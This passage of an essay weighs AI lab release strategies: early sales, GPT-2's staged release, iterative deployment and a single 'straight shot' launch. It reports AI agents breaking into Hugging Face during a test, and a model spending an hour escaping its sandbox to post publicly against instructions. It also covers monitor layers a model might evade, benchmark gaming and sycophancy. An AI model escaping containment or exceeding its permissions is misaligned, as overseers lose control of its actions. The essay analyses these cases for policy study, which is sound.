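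The arrangement suits a research lab because its customers do research too. Early users included a Princeton group that trained models to prove theorems and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They are likely to have problems similar to those of the lab's own staff, who need the same training software anyway. Two days before the launch, the lab also published some of the research behind the product, a study of when LoRA can match ordinary training.

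Tinker provides less of the other two benefits. Its revenue is limited because far fewer people train models than use them, and researchers who run training experiments reveal little about what an office worker or a nurse would want. The service also depends on other companies continuing to publish the weights of good models.

### Obligations that are hard to undo

Opponents of early sales argue that revenue creates obligations that a lab cannot easily escape, and the commercial labs' accounts support this argument. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in November, nearly all of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of this falls due by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year if spread evenly, a third more than Anthropic's annual rate of sales in October.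 Its cash, investments and credit line in September, plus the money from the listing, would cover roughly two years of these payments. After that, Anthropic needs either much higher sales or more investors, and it can't go back to being a small research lab.

Investors' demands have also changed the companies themselves. OpenAI's 2019 profit cap is the clearest case. The forum post *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* quotes a 2023 Economist report that a rule change would let the cap rise over time. Fortune (2024) reported that by the end of 2024 OpenAI regarded its structure as a disadvantage in raising money and wrote that it had to become "an enduring company". In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the structure with a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and in which investors hold conventional shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, shareholders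 benefit proportionally from any increase in the company's value, so the cap no longer exists.

The stock market may add to the pressure. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester expects public investors to demand predictable growth, which could conflict with Anthropic's plans for new technology. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but its experience this autumn gives some idea of the risk. According to 虎嗅网, it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion as its sales levelled off. A research-first lab has no sales forecast to miss, though it can disappoint its investors in many other ways.

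The commercial labs reply that they have kept control in the hands of people who can put the mission first. Anthropic must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation still controls the company. These arrangements allow the labs to turn down money but don't require it. They also aren't fixed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting Anthropic's founders and employees together overrule the trust.

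Anthropic's conduct shows that a lab with customers can give up revenue on principle, and conduct is better evidence than rules. Dubach recounts that the company refused to relax its restrictions on military use and ended up in a contracting dispute with the US government and a court fight. However, Anthropic could afford to lose some contracts because its sales were growing quickly. A company in OpenAI's position, with costs more than twice its revenue, would find the same decision harder.

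### What usage data cannot show

The other main objection is that usage data helps a lab improve what its users already do. Cursor, Anysphere's code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 Anysphere described how it retrains the model behind Tab on users' responses. Users make more than 400 million Tab requests a day.

In Anysphere's simplified example, the model scores 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets zero if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion scores on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The retrained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Hours or days of use produced this improvement, which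 few research groups could match without a product. But the score concerns only the next edit, so Anysphere could not learn from these responses, however many it collected, that a programmer would rather hand the whole task to an agent.

Commercial labs can answer that users also find new uses for a model. OpenAI built GPT-3 to handle ordinary text, but within weeks of its 2020 launch a developer, Sharif Shameem, showed it writing code for web pages from plain English descriptions. OpenAI later trained Codex, a version of GPT-3 specialised in code. In 2021 its researchers reported that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. They credited the idea to their own early experiments with GPT-3, so it isn't certain that customers led them to it, but customers had clearly seen the same possibility.

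The labs can also spend the money from sales on research that no customer has asked for. Mowshowitz says the core of Anthropic's business plan is automating AI research, and notes that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without this automation. Funding such research answers the objection about usage data better than the Codex example does. Shameem could discover GPT-3's ability to write code because the model already had some, but no customer could have found an ability that every model still lacked, such as learning from as little data as a child does. A lab that wants such an ability has to decide to look for it without being asked.

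## The case for releasing in stages

In 2019, before it had any products, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. The company now defends a much broader policy, iterative deployment, as the way to make AI safe. Someone who worked on the GPT-2 release says OpenAI has since misdescribed that release.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue for a page or more, often convincingly after a few tries, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for example in fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper and the smallest version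 of GPT-2, but held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

In February, OpenAI had no plan for a staged release. Its announcement described the decision as an experiment that might turn out to be wrong, and promised only to discuss it again in six months. OpenAI knew that some other groups could rebuild the model, and hoped to give researchers time to discuss the consequences before many of them did so. It began to use the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version and gave the two largest to selected partners.

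| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | About 250,000 sample texts per model and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector and a summary of the model's known biases |

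OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected the count.

Four research groups studied the model between release stages, including versions that were not yet public. A Cornell University team tested whether readers believed the model's writing. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at how extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect text from versions trained further on a particular subject.

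Readers found GPT-2 fairly convincing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which of the model's articles to show, as a propagandist would. Cornell researchers also compared different sizes of the model. People gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small gap between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. But a lab that compares each version only with the one already public can approve a long series of small increases in risk that it would have refused as a single large one.

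The Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Yet by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing spam and phishing, and in its technical report it attributed some of that interest to the press coverage in February. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Detection turned out to be the hardest problem. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a usable one would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The gap matters because people write most text. Suppose a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 human ones, so more than four-fifths of its flags will be wrong. With a detector that is right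 99.9% of the time, about one flag in eleven will be wrong.

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, OpenAI hoped the delay would allow time to test for bias, to prepare for misuse and for society to adapt. The delay helped most with misuse, because outside groups produced findings relevant to the next step. OpenAI probed the model for bias but said its probes were not comprehensive. Few institutions outside AI research, if any, appear to have adapted during those nine months.

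### The critics of 2019

Howard (2019) recorded in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers mostly disliked the February announcement, and that some accused OpenAI of courting the media. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that a few journalists had used the full model before outside researchers could, and that OpenAI had listed possible dangers without rigorously assessing them. It suggested giving academics full access.

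EFF also criticized OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw keeps it quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. No maker could issue a fix for believable fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the rest. In its May update, OpenAI addressed some of this criticism by bringing in outside researchers and describing a path to fuller release. But it never committed to a date, which Zhang (2019) had also asked for in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

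By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Within days of the third step, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published a replica of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that replication had made it pointless to withhold the original. OpenAI still waited until November because it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, which was the main benefit of the last ten weeks of delay.

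OpenAI's delay had some influence on other developers. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against publishing a large model of its own. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the biggest versions of Grover, their news-writing model, while they studied how to detect its output. One lab's delay gains little time if others publish, so OpenAI's delay was more useful because these groups voluntarily held back too.

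### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI gave its fullest defence of iterative deployment in March 2025, in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. Its argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI improves gradually, so the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. What a lab learns from one system helps it make the next one safe.
3. A lab can learn some of this only when people use the system in the real world.
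4. Society needs time with each system to adapt to it.
5. Therefore, deploying each system makes AI safer.

OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. A lab that expects such a leap can prepare only by practising, which means treating today's systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI says it treated GPT-2 this way.

The four premises aren't quite enough to support the conclusion. A release could teach a lab a lot and still do more damage than the lessons were worth, so the conclusion also depends on the damage from each release being small enough to repair. OpenAI partly accepts this. It expects that some future models may be too risky to release normally, and says it might test those in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself.

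In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks the damage is already too great. Chaudhry says gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them. Nolan also points out that OpenAI's text never mentions staged release. The omission is odd, because a trial on a small group is an obvious way to limit the damage.

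### If abilities jump

Even smooth progress inside a lab can reach the public in jumps, because the public sees only what the lab releases. If ability rises by g units a month and the lab releases a system every T months, each release brings a rise of g × T units. Releasing more often makes each jump smaller, which is a good argument against saving everything for one launch.

The same formula shows a conflict in OpenAI's position. If progress becomes four times as fast, a lab has to release four times as often to keep the steps the same size, which leaves it a quarter of the time to learn from each system before the next one comes out. OpenAI's argument depends on having both small steps and time to study each system, but at some speed a lab has to choose between them.

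Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI has already gone through several phase changes, meaning points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. The candidates from OpenAI alone are GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research.

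Most of these are debatable, because a model can seem like a leap to its users even when the lab's tests show gradual improvement. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 50 steps, and an AI agent must get every one of them right. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the whole attack about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 95% of the time. Gradual gains in reliability at each step can therefore turn an attack that rarely works into one that routinely does.

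A company that watched customers use the first agent would have seen it fail at almost every long task, and might reasonably have put off preparing for such attacks. A researcher who measured how well the agent did on individual steps would have had better warning. So even if OpenAI's first premise is true of the abilities that labs measure, it can mislead a lab that relies on watching customers use its products.

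### If a later system fails in a new way

Lessons carry over from one model to the next, sometimes for years. OpenAI developed a method with GPT-3 customers' prompts and later used it in ChatGPT. But the detection work on GPT-2 shows that a specific tool can become outdated much sooner than the general lesson behind it. In 2019 OpenAI observed that text from larger models was harder to detect and correctly expected the trend to continue. The detector it released in January 2023 for the models of that time recognised only 26% of machine-written text in its tests, and OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

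That failure was gradual and in the expected direction. Mowshowitz worries more about methods that work on every model until they fail on one. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including safety training, monitoring and security, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If each of four layers misses one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, only one action in 10,000 gets through. But the skills that let a model get around one layer may let it get around the others. If they always do, one action in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer. Mowshowitz suspects that when the stakes are high, the layers amount to one extra chance at most.

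Experience with weaker models could hide this problem. A model that isn't trying to evade its monitors will set off each layer for unrelated reasons, so the layers will look independent in the lab's records. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A lab that accepts this has to test for failures it hasn't yet seen in use.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of control and broke into systems at several organisations, including Hugging Face. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended iterative deployment in November, describing the break-ins as learning experiences and saying that the only way the company knew to make AI safe was to confront reality. But the evaluation group METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, reports that the agents were taking part in a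 cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was testing them and had not released them to customers. The attack is good evidence that labs discover some dangers by running into them, but it doesn't show that they need to release a model to the public to do so.

Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment makes sense only if a lab uses it partly to work out when to stop. Mowshowitz supported OpenAI's releases in 2025, but thought the company made them mainly for business reasons and that it was close to a coincidence that there were also safety reasons to make them. If so, the releases don't show whether OpenAI would put safety first when the two conflict.

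On 30 November 2026, the two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, both proposed ways to stop or at least slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

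Anthropic's waiting period extends staged release to a lab's own use of its models, where the public cannot see the steps. The company said it acted in advance, not in response to a particular security incident. That is sensible, but it departs from the purest form of OpenAI's doctrine, in which labs learn from deployment what precautions they need.

### Who has to prove the danger

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, took part in the GPT-2 decision and rejects the company's account of it. According to Nolan, Brundage wrote that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage. Brundage said that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a leap.

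The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the last point. They discuss fake news, abuse and spam from language models, and don't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. Brundage is only partly right on the first point, since the plan to release in increments appeared three months after the decision to withhold. OpenAI had also trained all four sizes before it announced the first, so what it learned from one size helped it decide when to publish the next but came too late to improve how it built the next. GPT-2 was therefore a staged release, and it is more accurate to say that it "foreshadowed" iterative deployment than that it was "consistent" with it.

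Brundage worried mainly about future decisions. If OpenAI treats its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake that came from an outdated theory, anyone who wants to delay a later model will have a harder time arguing for it. He feared a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting, and otherwise the company keeps releasing models.

Suppose a lab delays a model whenever it sees a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm. Even if its estimates are perfect, about nineteen of every twenty delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. Someone who judged the policy by the first few cases would probably call it alarmist. Whether the policy is good depends on how the harm from the rare disaster compares with the harm from twenty delays, and the GPT-2 case alone could never have shown that. Mowshowitz similarly says that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only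 in hindsight.

Mowshowitz is less accurate about how the precaution worked. He says the point of iterative deployment is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off, and that this happened with GPT-2. OpenAI could not have turned off the versions of GPT-2 it had already published, because anyone could download the weights. It could only have withheld the next one. Hosted access, which OpenAI adopted with GPT-3, does let the developer turn a model off.

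OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it seems to have revised the disputed passage within days. In the version Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI described the earlier caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. In the current version, "outsized" replaces "disproportionate", and OpenAI writes that it "initially" didn't release the model.

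OpenAI's *Our principles* comes closest to a fuller reply. It calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but says that fear led the company to discover iterative deployment. This agrees with much of Brundage's history, but Brundage objected to the reasoning that the worry was misplaced because nothing happened.

### Does release prepare the public?

OpenAI has long argued that people adapt to AI by living with it. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. In February 2026 Sam Altman said this approach had been "working surprisingly well so far", according to Dataquest's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*.

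Zhang, a critic of the GPT-2 delay, gave the most specific account of how release might protect people. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people knew it was possible. Photoshop let even schoolchildren do the same, but it did less damage than people had feared because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected the same of machine-written text, and wanted OpenAI to publish the full model so that people would learn to be sceptical.

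*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also didn't require releasing the full model. By May 2019 anyone could try the smaller versions of GPT-2 on a website called TalkToTransformer, and a visitor would have learned within a few minutes that machines could write plausible news. A staged release could therefore create most of the public awareness that a full release would, while withholding some of the full model's ability.

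Awareness protects people much less from destructive uses. As Zhang put it, knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Today's models can find flaws in software, and if a hospital's records system has one, it needs to be fixed, however well the staff understand AI. Extra time before a wider release helps the hospital only if someone uses it to fix the system, which was part of the reasoning behind Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

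Some survey evidence suggests that several years of exposure to released models has taught the public more about present AI than about what is coming. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, compares August surveys of the company's staff and of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

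The surveys don't prove that exposure taught the public anything, because people also learn about AI from the news. Comparing adults who use AI every day with adults who never do would be a better test. Anthropic's staff are also unusual, because they see models before release and because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI lab. Still, events since August have supported their forecast. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859.

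How much the gap matters depends on how long people need to prepare. Iterative deployment works well for someone who can change their habits in a week, because they only need to know what today's models do. A student choosing a four-year degree has to guess what models will do by the time they graduate. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and labs release a new model every four months, labs will have released six more models by the time the law passes, and a few weeks of staged access for each model will hardly change that.

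People who must plan that far ahead need forecasts as well as experience. In its first GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI recommended that governments monitor AI's effects on society more systematically and measure how its abilities were progressing. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, still supported that recommendation five years later, according to Willison. But Clark had become more wary of using imagined future risks to justify policy, because their timing and severity are so hard to predict.

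## The case for one launch when the system is ready

A lab that releases a series of systems has to keep responding to the market while its main research is unfinished. Supporters of a single milestone launch want to finish the research first. Safe Superintelligence's "straight shot" is the purest form of this plan. The company's chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, is the plan's best-known defender, although he has had doubts about it since 2025.

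### What a lab avoids by waiting

Rival launches can now come only days apart. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released five mid-sized or cheaper models within weeks of each other. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. At that pace, a team that finds a worrying flaw may have only days to decide whether it is serious enough to let the other company launch first. A lab that sells nothing can spend a year working on the same flaw because it has no customers to lose.

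Waiting also keeps systems that are only partly safe out of use. Once people depend on a model, its developer can find it hard to withdraw the model, even if it runs on the developer's own servers. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which tended to flatter users, with GPT-5. So many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A lab can drop a design much more easily if nobody outside has used it.

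Customers of a successful product also expect the next model to be better at the same tasks from its first day, and a new kind of system might not be. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever compares the superintelligence he has in mind to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Most tests measure what a model can already do, so such a system might score below the models that companies sell. A lab with customers would struggle to launch it, and might have abandoned the research long before then.

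Yet a lab that sells its models can still hold one back. McKay (2026), in *No OpenAI IPO Until the AI Stops Going Rogue*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of "issues with alignment". Commercial pressure evidently didn't force the company to release a model it distrusted. But OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day and had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale seven weeks later, so it could give up one model and still compete.

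### Sutskever's second thoughts

When Patel asked whether Safe Superintelligence still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He then argued both sides.

He defended the plan by saying that companies in the market have to join a "rat race", which forces them into difficult trade-offs, while a lab outside it can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready, and not before." Earlier in the interview, he described one way launches may distort research. Researchers want a new model to do well on well-known tests when it comes out, so they design training exercises that resemble the tests. The model then gets excellent scores but still makes elementary mistakes in ordinary work. For example, when asked to fix a bug in a program, it introduces a second, and when asked to fix that one, it brings back the first.

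Sutskever offered this only as a possible explanation, based partly on what he had heard about other companies. A lab with no launch date has less reason to train for the tests, though it may still want good scores to show its investors.

His case against the plan was that people can't grasp powerful AI from descriptions. An essay about what AI will do may interest a reader, but watching an AI do those things has an incomparably greater effect. He called this a reason for the company not to take a pure straight shot.

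He gave two reasons why the company might change its plan. The practical one was that the research might take a long time. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years (about 2030 to 2045). If that took until 2045, Safe Superintelligence would have relied on investors' money for 21 years. The other reason was that he saw value in the most powerful AI being out in the world and affecting it.

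Later in the conversation, Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." He compared imagining future AI to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail, who can discuss it but doesn't feel it. He thinks most people who work on AI have the same trouble, and his remedy was "You've got to be showing the thing." He added that this might affect his company's plans.

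He also predicted that as AI became visibly powerful, fierce competitors would begin to work together on safety, governments and the public would want to do something, and AI companies would become much more paranoid about their own systems. If he is right, a lab that hides a powerful system delays all of these reactions. The familiar claim is that society needs time to adapt, but his prediction implies that people at other labs also need to see the system.

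The prediction about paranoia has held up fairly well. By the end of September 2026, according to McKay, OpenAI had halted some training and put off its stock market listing until it could make confident safety claims. It did so after its models took a series of unauthorised actions, the worst of them the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack began in a test, and the staff of a secretive lab could learn from their own systems in the same way, although people outside the lab could not.

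### What comes out first

Patel objected that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever replied that a straight shot would also end in a gradual release: "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan." For him, the open question was what a lab should release first.

The remaining disagreement is much narrower than the phrase "straight shot" suggests. Take the lab that wants its chemistry model, Heron, to discover an antibiotic unaided. Under iterative deployment, outsiders first use Heron 1, which makes frequent mistakes and can't do much damage. Under a straight shot, the lab first gives outsiders the finished Heron, perhaps forty chemists at a time. Either way, it then widens access in steps. But with a straight shot, its first release is its most capable system, so it must have learned in private whatever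 it needs to know to make that release safe.

Sutskever's idea of superintelligence makes those later steps harder to check. He imagines releasing a system that is eager to learn and goes through a period of trial and error in each job. Unlike the model in an ordinary staged release, this system would change between steps, and some of the changes would come from users. The lab would have to test it again before each step and keep testing it between steps.

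Patel pointed out that many copies of such a system could learn different jobs at once and pool what they learned. The combined system could then become superintelligent through use, even if nobody improved the underlying software. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, though he thought the speed was hard to predict. If Patel is right, the largest gain in ability might come after the launch, when the lab has the least control over what the system learns. The straight shot would then postpone the hardest part of gradual release without making it easier.

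### How rivals use a release

Supporters of waiting also say that every release speeds up competitors. A new product can show rivals that customers want it, or simply that it can be built. Sutskever told Patel that if one lab released a system that learned like a person, the others would not see how it worked, but they would know "that something different is possible, and that is information." They would then try to work out the method.

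Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without knowing how its developer built it. In distillation, they send the model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argues that Chinese developers' unauthorized distillation of American models helps China remain "an even faster follower." Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent distillation, because rivals need only hosted access, but they can't distill a model that no outsider can query.

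Suppose a lab makes four advances, six months apart, and a rival needs four months to copy each one after seeing it. If the lab releases each advance as soon as it makes it, the rival is four months behind when the last one comes out. If the lab keeps all four secret until the end, the rival is 16 months behind, assuming it must copy them one after another. But if the rival has already found three of the four by itself, the lead is four months, the same as it would have been without secrecy.

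The argument therefore depends on the lab having ideas that others won't soon find. Sutskever evidently thinks he has some. When Patel asked how people learn from so little data, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. Yet he expects several labs to create very powerful AI at roughly the same time, which would make a long lead unlikely.

Sutskever also sees a benefit in copying. In the market so far, he says, one company produces an advance, others scramble to produce something similar, and competition pushes prices down. He expects this to help spread the gains from superintelligence too. A lab that prevented all copying would keep those gains, and the power that came with them, to itself.

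### ChatGPT and Claude in 2022

ChatGPT is the standard example of a release that hurried a competitor. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to the New York Times, and the company created a "green lane" to shorten fairness and safety reviews of its AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A promotional example contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

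Google knew how to build a chatbot before ChatGPT launched. It had shown its conversational model LaMDA in 2021, and OpenAI had published its training method in March 2022, when paying customers could already use early models of the GPT-3.5 type. None of this caused as much alarm as ChatGPT did. In November, about a million people signed up for the free chat window in five days, which revealed how much demand there was. A research paper or a developer service may therefore do much less to start a race than a popular product, even when it discloses more about the method.

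Anthropic could have released such a product first, since it already had the early Claude that it was keeping for safety studies. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast four years later that the company had held Claude back because it feared an arms race that would leave too little time for safety. He called the decision "very commercially expensive." Amodei has an interest in telling the story this way, but Anthropic gave a similar reason in March 2023, when it said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

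*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares OpenAI's conduct with Anthropic's. It treats Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. The delay imposed what the report calls installment costs, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. The report argues that this made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, and contrasts the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison led to a dispute with Sam Altman.

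The signal had a weakness, which the paper also notes. Anthropic explained the delay after it was over, in the middle of a long document on its website, and few people paid attention. Rivals could hardly have followed the example while the delay was happening.

There is also some evidence that Claude influenced the race before it was released. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, a rumour about Claude sped up a competitor's launch even though Anthropic had held the product back.

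The two cases suggest that a release can push a rival into weakening its safety reviews, and that a lab can wait several months without serious harm to itself. We can't tell from them how much later the race would have begun if OpenAI had waited too. Meta had put a chatbot online in August 2022 and the startup Character.AI opened one in September, so somebody would probably have discovered the demand for chatbots before long. The cases also don't show that Anthropic's restraint slowed anyone down. Anthropic held back only until another company released a similar product, and such a policy can delay a race only while every capable lab follows it.

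### PowerCool

A small incident in 2026 shows more clearly how quickly an idea can spread once it is public. The nanoGPT speedrun is an open contest in training a small language model of 124 million parameters. In one version, the model's design and data are fixed, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has tested agents on it. Contestants can change only the optimizer (the procedure for adjusting the weights) and related settings. They try to reach a target accuracy in as few training steps as possible.

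OpenAI gave the contest to an internal model as a test. The model devised a new schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Training usually ends with a cooldown, in which the rate falls so that the weights can settle. In the new schedule, called PowerCool, the rate falls along a power-law curve. With an exponent of two, for instance, it would be a quarter of its starting value halfway through the cooldown, compared with half under a linear schedule.

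OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model instead spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive records then cited it, going from 3,030 steps down to 2,890.

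Prime Intellect was running Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's main competitor, as an agent, and it produced one of the submissions that used PowerCool. Opus found the earlier submission, built on it and gave credit. Prime Intellect observed that such agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas, and needed other people's published records to keep improving. If this is generally true, a published idea may now be more useful to rivals than it used to be, since they can set agents to work on it immediately.

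This example supports only a limited conclusion. The contest exists so that people can build on each other's work, and the idea is traceable only because contestants customarily give credit. PowerCool is a single change to a schedule, which a competent programmer could copy in minutes, whereas a frontier model also depends on data, chips and a great deal of unwritten experience. The later records included other improvements, so they are evidence that contestants used PowerCool but not of how much it helped.

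They also can't show how soon someone else would have found it. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 later runs by 18 models. The best run, by Anthropic's Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, and no other model got below 2,890. With agents searching on that scale, a simple trick may not stay secret for long, even if its inventor says nothing.

For a lab planning a single launch, how the trick got out may matter more than how far it spread. No employee leaked it, and no executive chose to publish it. A lab that gives long tasks to its own AI agents can lose secrets through them, so a plan to release nothing now depends partly on how well the lab can contain its models.

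### What secrecy hides

If a lab keeps a dangerous ability secret, the people who might need to protect themselves from it don't know it exists. Governments may not know either, because many of their rules take effect only when a developer releases or sells something. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model when it deploys the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A lab that deploys nothing and earns nothing has neither duty, however capable its system is, though it may still have to report serious incidents.

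A lab can withhold a model without hiding what it can do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says Anthropic did not intend to release the model to the public. Anthropic had judged it too skilled at cyberattacks. Publishing such a document would break a lab's commitment to release nothing before a single launch, but the lab could give officials the same information in confidence or let them test the system. This would answer much of the objection about governments. It would do little for the public, and Sutskever's own argument suggests that even officials would learn less from a document than from watching the system work.

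Silence also makes a lab's restraint hard to recognise. *Decoding Intentions* could describe Anthropic's delay as costly because Anthropic later showed that it had had something worth selling. Outsiders can't tell whether Safe Superintelligence is holding back a remarkable system or has none. In August 2026 Globes repeated claims that people close to Sutskever were already testing a model. It also cited a post by a Toronto researcher who had used a model from an unnamed company and was amazed by how much it remembered. Competitors who believe such stories may speed up, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2022, but they can't check whether there is anything to race against.

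### The lead and the shock

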